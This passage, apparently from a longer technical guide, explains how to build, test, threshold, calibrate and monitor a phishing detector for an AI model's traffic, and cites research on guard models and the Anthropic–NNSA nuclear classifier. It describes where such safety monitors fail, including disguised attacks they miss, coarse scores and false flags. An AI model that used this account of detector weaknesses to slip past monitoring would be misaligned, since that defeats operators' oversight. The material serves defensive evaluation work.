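A team building a phishing classifier could use its guidance page in the same way, with the definition as the restricted list and the exclusions and hard negatives as the permitted list. The team would have far less money than Anthropic to find and fix weaknesses.

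### A trained classifier behind the phishing rule

Suppose the team trains a classifier and runs it on the 5,000 conversations the rule flags each day. O'Brien and colleagues also applied rules first and a classifier second in their training-data filter.

| One day's traffic | Phishing | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 200 | 99,800 |
| Flagged by the rule | 190 | 4,810 |
| Kept by the classifier | 170 | 240 |

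The whole system has a recall of 170 / 200, or 85%, and a precision of 170 / 410, or about 41%. On its own test data, the classifier would appear to have a recall of 89%, because it never receives the ten phishing conversations that the rule missed. In general:

system recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on what the first stage passes on

A classifier can't recover what the first-stage rule misses, so even a perfect one would leave the system at 95%. The team would have to loosen or replace the rule to catch the last ten.

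This system is much more precise than the rule alone, but the prompted model could do the same job. Run on the conversations the rule flags, the prompted model would catch about 175 phishing conversations a day, and its input would cost about 75 cents. If it also kept 340 harmless conversations for review, the trained classifier would save staff three and a half hours a day by comparison but miss five more phishing attempts. An operator short of reviewers might accept that, while one that cares most about catching fraud would keep the prompted model.

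A trained classifier might be more useful in place of the rule, since it isn't limited to a list of phrases. Suppose it passes 8,000 conversations a day to the prompted model, including 198 of the 200 positives, and the prompted model catches 90% of those positives. Recall would be 89%, for about $1.20 a day in input costs. But running the prompted model on everything gives 90% recall for $15 a day, with nothing to train or maintain. For this operator, the simpler system is probably the better choice unless it produces too many false flags or responds too slowly. With a thousand times the traffic, the difference would be nearly $14,000 a day, and the trained classifier would soon pay for itself.

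## How do you test the detector and decide what to flag?

The comparisons between phishing detectors assumed exactly 200 positives a day. In practice, the builders have to estimate each detector's precision and recall from labelled samples, and choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Three test sets

The builders need a collection rich in phishing to test recall, because a random sample of traffic contains too little of it. They also need a random sample to measure how often the detector will flag ordinary users, which they can't estimate from the phishing-rich collection.

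| Test set | Contents | What it measures | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sample | 2,000 conversations chosen at random | False flags in ordinary use | Recall, because it contains about four positives |
| Targeted cases | 50 positives that cover the known types of phishing, and 300 hard negatives | Whether the detector follows the guidance on difficult cases | How common those cases are |
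| Adversarial set | 100 disguised positives, and harmless texts with the same disguises | Which disguises fool the detector | How many attackers use them |

Suppose the prompted model flags ten harmless conversations in the traffic sample. Its false positive rate is then about 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.9%. That interval corresponds to 270 to 920 false flags a day.

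A curated collection of harmless prompts is a poor substitute for this sample. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. At that threshold, it flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 harmless cases. On 192 new harmless cases, it produced 15 false alarms with one model and 69 with another. The new cases used different request templates and source formats, and either change could explain the increase.

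Adversarial results should include a separate score for each disguise. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors that were very good overall at ranking attacks above harmless prompts but missed most attacks of a particular type at a strict threshold. Giving a detector more reference examples of one type of attack could also make it worse at detecting others, so the phishing team should rerun the whole adversarial set after fixing a weakness to misspellings.

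Pooling the three sets would produce figures that depend on how many examples the team put in each set, so they wouldn't measure performance on any real mix of text. If the detector catches 45 of the 50 targeted positives and 60 of the 100 disguised ones, its pooled recall is 70%. If the team then adds 100 more disguised positives and the detector catches 60 of them, pooled recall falls to 66%, although the detector hasn't changed.

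#### Keeping the final set unseen

The builders also need to hold back some conversations until they have chosen the prompt, the rules and the threshold. Suppose they try 20 prompts, each with a true recall of 90%, on the same 50 positives. If the prompts made independent errors, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one scored 96% or more. Real prompts tend to miss the same conversations, which reduces the effect, but the best prompt's score is still likely to be higher than its true recall.

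It makes sense to draw the final set from later weeks than the development data, because the detector will always run on conversations that took place after it was built. Once the builders use an error in the final set to improve the detector, that set becomes development data and they need a new final set.

### How much can a sample show?

If the detector catches 45 of 50 positives, its recall is 90%, but another 50 might have given a different answer. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true values that fit the result. With p as the observed share, n as the number of positives and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

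(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the detector catches 45 of 50 positives, this gives an interval of about 79% to 96%, so a detector that scored 84% on another 50 positives could easily be just as good. With 450 of 500, the interval narrows to 87% to 92%.

The calculation treats the 50 positives as a random sample of all phishing conversations. A phrase search doesn't produce a random sample, so the builders also have to look for phishing among the conversations the detector didn't flag.

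The phishing rule leaves 95,000 conversations a day unflagged. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no phishing. If the true share of phishing were q, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q) to the power of 1,000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to get this limit. The rule could therefore be missing up to about 285 phishing conversations a day (0.3% of 95,000). It catches 190, so its recall might be as low as 190 / (190 + 285), or 40%.

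The sample's estimate of recall would be 100%. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) warns about this in legal document searches, where lawyers need to know whether they have missed relevant files. In one of his examples, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so its recall is 25%. If assessors read 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 unretrieved ones, their estimate of recall averages 31%. About one time in 20, none of the unretrieved documents they read are relevant, and they conclude that recall is perfect. Webber points out that anyone who evaluates their own search and reports only the estimate has an incentive to keep the sample small.

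To show that the phishing rule's recall was at least 90%, reviewers would have to read about 13,500 unflagged conversations and find no phishing. That would take more than 110 hours at 30 seconds each. The test would probably fail anyway, because the rule misses ten phishing conversations a day and a sample that large would likely include one or two of them.

### Weighting an enriched sample

Reviewers learn more per hour if they read more of the conversations that are likely to be phishing. The builders then have to correct for the uneven sampling. They divide the traffic into groups, called strata, label a random sample from each, and scale up:

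estimated positives in a stratum = size of stratum × positives found / number labelled

Recall is the estimated number of positives in the flagged strata divided by the estimated number in all strata. Precision is the estimated number of positives in the flagged strata divided by the number of conversations flagged.

Webber notes that when several searches cover the same documents, their overlaps form natural strata. The phishing team can use its two detectors this way. Suppose the team is testing the prompted model, which flags 679 conversations a day.

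| Stratum | Conversations | Labelled | Phishing found | Estimated phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 679 | 200 | 53 | 180 |
| Flagged only by the rule | 4,485 | 600 | 2 | 15 |
| Flagged by neither | 94,836 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers found 55 phishing conversations, 53 that the model had flagged (first row) and 2 that it had missed (second row). Each one in the first row represents about 3.4 conversations and each one in the second about 7.5, so the weighted estimate of recall is 180 / 195, or 92%, compared with 96% unweighted. Precision is 180 / 679, or about 27%, with an interval of 21% to 33%.

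The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision estimate. In the second stratum, reviewers found two positives in 600 conversations, which is consistent with a total of 4 to 54. The third stratum could still contain about 285 positives. Weighting corrects the bias from uneven sampling, but it adds no information about the conversations nobody read.

Stratifying the sample can still make the estimates much steadier. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared random sampling with drawing 60 observations from each of ten strata, repeating the exercise 1,000 times. With stratification, the reported spread fell from 0.034 to 0.014 for the recall estimates and from 0.045 to 0.036 for the precision estimates.

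### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the detector gives a conversation a probability p of being phishing. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss, while flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. For phishing, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If each false flag takes two minutes of staff time, that ratio means the operator would give up 100 minutes of staff time to avoid one miss. People who handle fraud complaints can say whether that is too little.

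A threshold of 2% is much lower than the 50% many people are used to, and it means staff will read a conversation even when there is a 98% chance that it is harmless. Most flagged conversations will score higher than the threshold, so overall precision should be well above 2%.

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 would ignore how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that, with accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. If the best possible F1 were 0.60, the threshold would be 0.30, and the detector would not flag a conversation with a 25% probability of phishing. The expected harm of leaving that conversation unflagged would equal 12.5 false alarms, against 0.75 for flagging it.

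#### Making the scores mean something

The cost formula works only if the scores are calibrated, which means about 2% of the conversations scored at 2% are phishing. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the guard models of its time were not calibrated. Builders can usually correct the scores, but the standard methods need labelled examples from the text the detector will run on.

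A classifier trained on enriched data will also give scores that are too high for real traffic. In the phishing team's development data, 10% of conversations are positive, compared with 0.2% of the traffic. The builders can correct for this by converting the score into odds:

odds on traffic = odds on development data × (0.002 / 0.998) / (0.10 / 0.90)

A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 on the development data. In real traffic, the odds fall to 0.018 to 1, a probability of 1.8%, just below the threshold. This correction assumes that the negatives in both sets are alike, but the development set has many more hard negatives, so the true probability is probably higher. The builders should label some real conversations that score near the threshold and count how many are phishing.

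Once the scores are calibrated, the operator can change the threshold without retraining if the harm from false positives or false negatives changes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the operator can do the same if positives become more or less common.

#### When a model gives only a few scores

Models prompted for a score often return one of a few round numbers, which leaves few places to set a threshold. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude gave 11 different values and GPT-4o gave 10, while a fine-tuned BERT classifier gave 1,176.

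They wanted each detector to flag no more than 1% of legitimate emails. With a threshold chosen on validation data in the usual way, Claude flagged 4.0%. They then used conformal calibration, which ranks each new email's score against the scores of a separate set of legitimate emails. The system flags the new email if (1 + k) / (n + 1) is 1% or less, where n is the number of emails in that set and k is the number that score at least as high as the new one.

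| Detector | Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Usual threshold | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| BERT | Conformal | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Usual threshold | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Usual threshold | 88.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 56.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o lost so much recall because lowering the threshold to the next available score would have produced too many false positives. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave it 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2%, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The recall figures are a poor guide to detecting phishing in conversations, because 71% of the positives were ordinary spam and the emails came from old public collections that a simple program could tell apart. Coarse scores should still be a problem there, though.

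Models that reason before they answer can be even harder to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which presents a rival guard that labels without reasoning, found that one reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When limited to a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A phishing team whose prompt returns only yes or no has the same difficulty. The team can ask for a score, average several runs, or use a second detector to rank the flagged conversations.

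### Separate thresholds for logging, review and blocking

An operator doesn't have to treat every flag the same way. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out when a decision should go to a person, given a fixed cost for each review. For phishing, the rule would be:

- Leave the conversation alone if its probability is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss.
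- Block it automatically if its probability is above 1 − (the cost of a review / the cost of a wrongful block).
- Send everything in between to staff.

If a review costs 1, a miss 50 and a wrongful block 20, staff should review every conversation with a probability of phishing between 2% and 95%. The lower limit is exactly 1/50 because the operator pays for a review even when the conversation turns out to be phishing. If a review cost more than about 14, the operator should always let the detector decide. The calculation assumes that staff are always right, so an operator whose reviewers often disagree should value reviews less.

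Logging can start lower, perhaps at 0.5%, because a log entry takes no staff time until someone investigates. Logging still poses a privacy risk, so the operator might keep the score and a reference number but delete the text on its normal schedule.

The blocking threshold needs the strongest evidence. If staff check 60 conversations above it and find none harmless, up to about 5% of blocks could still be wrongful, which is the highest share acceptable given the relative harm of each kind of mistake.

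#### Thresholds based on false positives

Security teams often set thresholds by false positive rate. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the example of one score that triggers blocking at a rate of 0.1%, an alert at 1% and escalation at 10%. On the invented assistant's traffic, those rates would produce about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 false flags a day. Ten thousand would overwhelm the staff, so the right rates depend on the number of conversations as well as on the tool.

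This approach needs only harmless examples, which are easy to find, but a strict threshold requires a great many of them. Berlin calculates that estimating a false positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value requires about 4 / (r² × p) examples.

| Target false positive rate | Within half its value | Within a quarter | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
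| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

Before a day of unlabelled traffic could be used to set the threshold, reviewers would have to read the highest-scoring conversations and remove the phishing. Although 99.8% of the traffic is harmless, a threshold of 0.1% depends on the top 100 scores out of 100,000. With 200 phishing conversations in the traffic, most of those 100 could be phishing, and the threshold would be far too high.

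A false positive rate stays the same when phishing becomes more common, but it doesn't show whether the flags are worth reading. The team could therefore choose its thresholds by weighing the harm of missed phishing against the harm of false flags, then record the false positive rate at each threshold so that it can set equivalent ones after updating the detector.

### The nuclear classifier

A detector can do very well on prepared tests and still produce unexpected results in real conversations. One example is the classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It is meant to flag conversations in which someone may be seeking help with nuclear weapons, but not the many conversations about reactors, medicine or arms control.

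The main difficulty was secrecy on both sides. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. As Anthropic describes it, the work went through these stages:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, trying to obtain dangerous information.
2. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones, at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
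3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected the error. On the phishing assistant's traffic, a 5.2% miss rate would mean about ten misses a day, while a 5.2% false-flag rate would mean more than 5,000 false flags a day.

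The published percentages are consistent only if about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. Even with no false positives among those 80, the true false-positive rate could be nearly 4%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it got the final figures from prompts it hadn't already used to refine the classifier.

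Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Real conversations were often more ambiguous than the synthetic prompts, which were clearly harmful or harmless. Anthropic's existing tool for summarising groups of flagged conversations used the extra context from each group and correctly identified these as harmless discussion of current events.

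The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were meant to look dangerous, and Anthropic gives no precision or recall for real traffic. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier makes mistakes, though it is good evidence that expert indicators and synthetic tests can produce a usable detector when neither partner can share its data.

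A phishing detector could have the same trouble after a bank loses its customers' data. Thousands of people might paste in the bank's genuine warning and ask what to do, and a traffic sample from the previous month would contain nothing like it.

### Results by language and group

An average can hide a detector's failures for some users. If 90% of phishing messages are in English and the detector catches 95% of those messages, overall recall will be 90% even if the detector catches only 45% of those in other languages.

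Markov and colleagues acknowledged that only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 moderation model were in languages other than English, and that they hadn't rigorously tested the model in those languages. The word "gay" could also raise a text's hate score, and "her" its sexual score. Adding balanced synthetic examples reduced these word-related errors but didn't eliminate them.

Recall is hard to measure for a group with few positive examples. If the detector catches eight of ten Portuguese phishing conversations, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 49% to 94%. The builders need to collect more positives in each major language, preferably written by people who speak it, because examples translated from English still describe the scams used in English. Until they have enough, they should report the count and the interval with the percentage.

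False flags are easier to compare because harmless conversations are plentiful. If the detector flags 5 of 1,000 harmless conversations in English and 20 of 1,000 in Spanish, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The builders can test whether a group's name causes the flags by changing only the nationality in a harmless request, such as one about sending money to relatives, and checking whether the score changes.

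A separate threshold for Spanish could lower the Spanish false positive rate to the English level, but it would also lower recall in Spanish. More Spanish examples or clearer guidance would be better if the team has the resources.

### Monitoring after launch

A team should watch for changes in both attackers' methods and harmless traffic. Berlin argues that attackers change their methods quickly while harmless traffic stays comparatively stable. This is probably true most weeks, but the nuclear classifier's trouble with the news came from a change in harmless traffic.

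The daily number of flags is the easiest warning sign to track. A sudden rise might come from a phishing campaign, a news story or a change to the model, and reading 50 of the new flags will usually reveal the cause. A fall is easier to overlook and may be worse, because attackers could have found wording that the detector misses.

Staff reviews provide a continuous estimate of precision. Estimating recall requires fresh labels from unflagged conversations, and labelling a sample of 1,000 a week takes about eight hours. After 14 weeks the team would have read 14,000 conversations. If it had found no phishing that the rule missed, the upper limit on missed phishing would have fallen from 285 a day to about 20. Combining the weeks assumes that the traffic stayed much the same, so the team should also look at the latest weeks separately.

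The team can estimate the error rate more precisely from the same number of labels by sampling likely errors more often and giving each one less weight in the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) applies this method within each stratum. On a set of handwritten digits, it estimated the error rate from 100 labels about as precisely as random sampling would from 900. The gain was much smaller on other data, such as 1.4 times on credit defaults, and a simpler method did better on some sets. The method was tested on tables and images, not text. It relies on the detector's own scores to find likely errors, so confident mistakes can still be hard to find. Every unflagged conversation should keep some chance of selection.

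Before relying on a monitor, the team can test it on replayed traffic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes simulations in which one type of harmful text gradually grows to 30% of the traffic. A phishing team could add copies of a new scam to last month's conversations, at a rate much lower than 30%, and count how many days pass before anyone would notice.

### When the definition or the detector changes

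When the definition changes, the team relabels only the conversations the change affects. Other changes need new tests but few or no new labels.

| What changed | What to relabel | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The definition became wider | Negatives that the changed question decided | Recall on the newly included cases, then all three test sets |
| The definition became narrower | Positives that depended on the changed rule | False flags on the newly excluded cases, then all three test sets |
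| The model or prompt changed | Nothing | All three test sets, then calibration and thresholds |
| The cost of a mistake changed | Nothing | The threshold |
| The traffic changed | A new random sample | False positives, recall and calibration |

The team should score the old detector against both the old and the new labels before changing it. Suppose version 1.3 of the guidance adds answers to security questions, so 12 more conversations a day count as positives, and the detector already catches three of them. Its recall falls from 180 / 200 to 183 / 212, or from 90% to 86%, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Without the comparison, someone might spend a week looking for a fault in the model.

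A ruling can also affect other categories. When Berlin and Swanda revised their harassment definition, they moved threats used for phishing and fraud into the non-violent crime category, so a team that made the same change would need to retest both detectors. Berlin and Swanda reported their results on two collections they hadn't used for revisions, which avoids testing a definition on the conversations that shaped it.

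A new model can make old thresholds wrong even when the definition stays the same, because a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in both models. Bista and colleagues recommend finalizing the new model, then scoring a fresh set of legitimate examples before setting thresholds and launching it. Berlin's method converts each new model's scores to a common scale, on which 0.5 always corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a test on card fraud, the false positive rates on new transactions were within 2.3% of their targets, for targets as low as 0.1%, though text may be less predictable than card payments.

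Teams that use a prompted model through another company's service may not know when the model has changed. They can run the same 500 labelled conversations through it every week and compare its answers with the previous week's. If many more answers change than usual, they should repeat the full tests before trusting the old thresholds.
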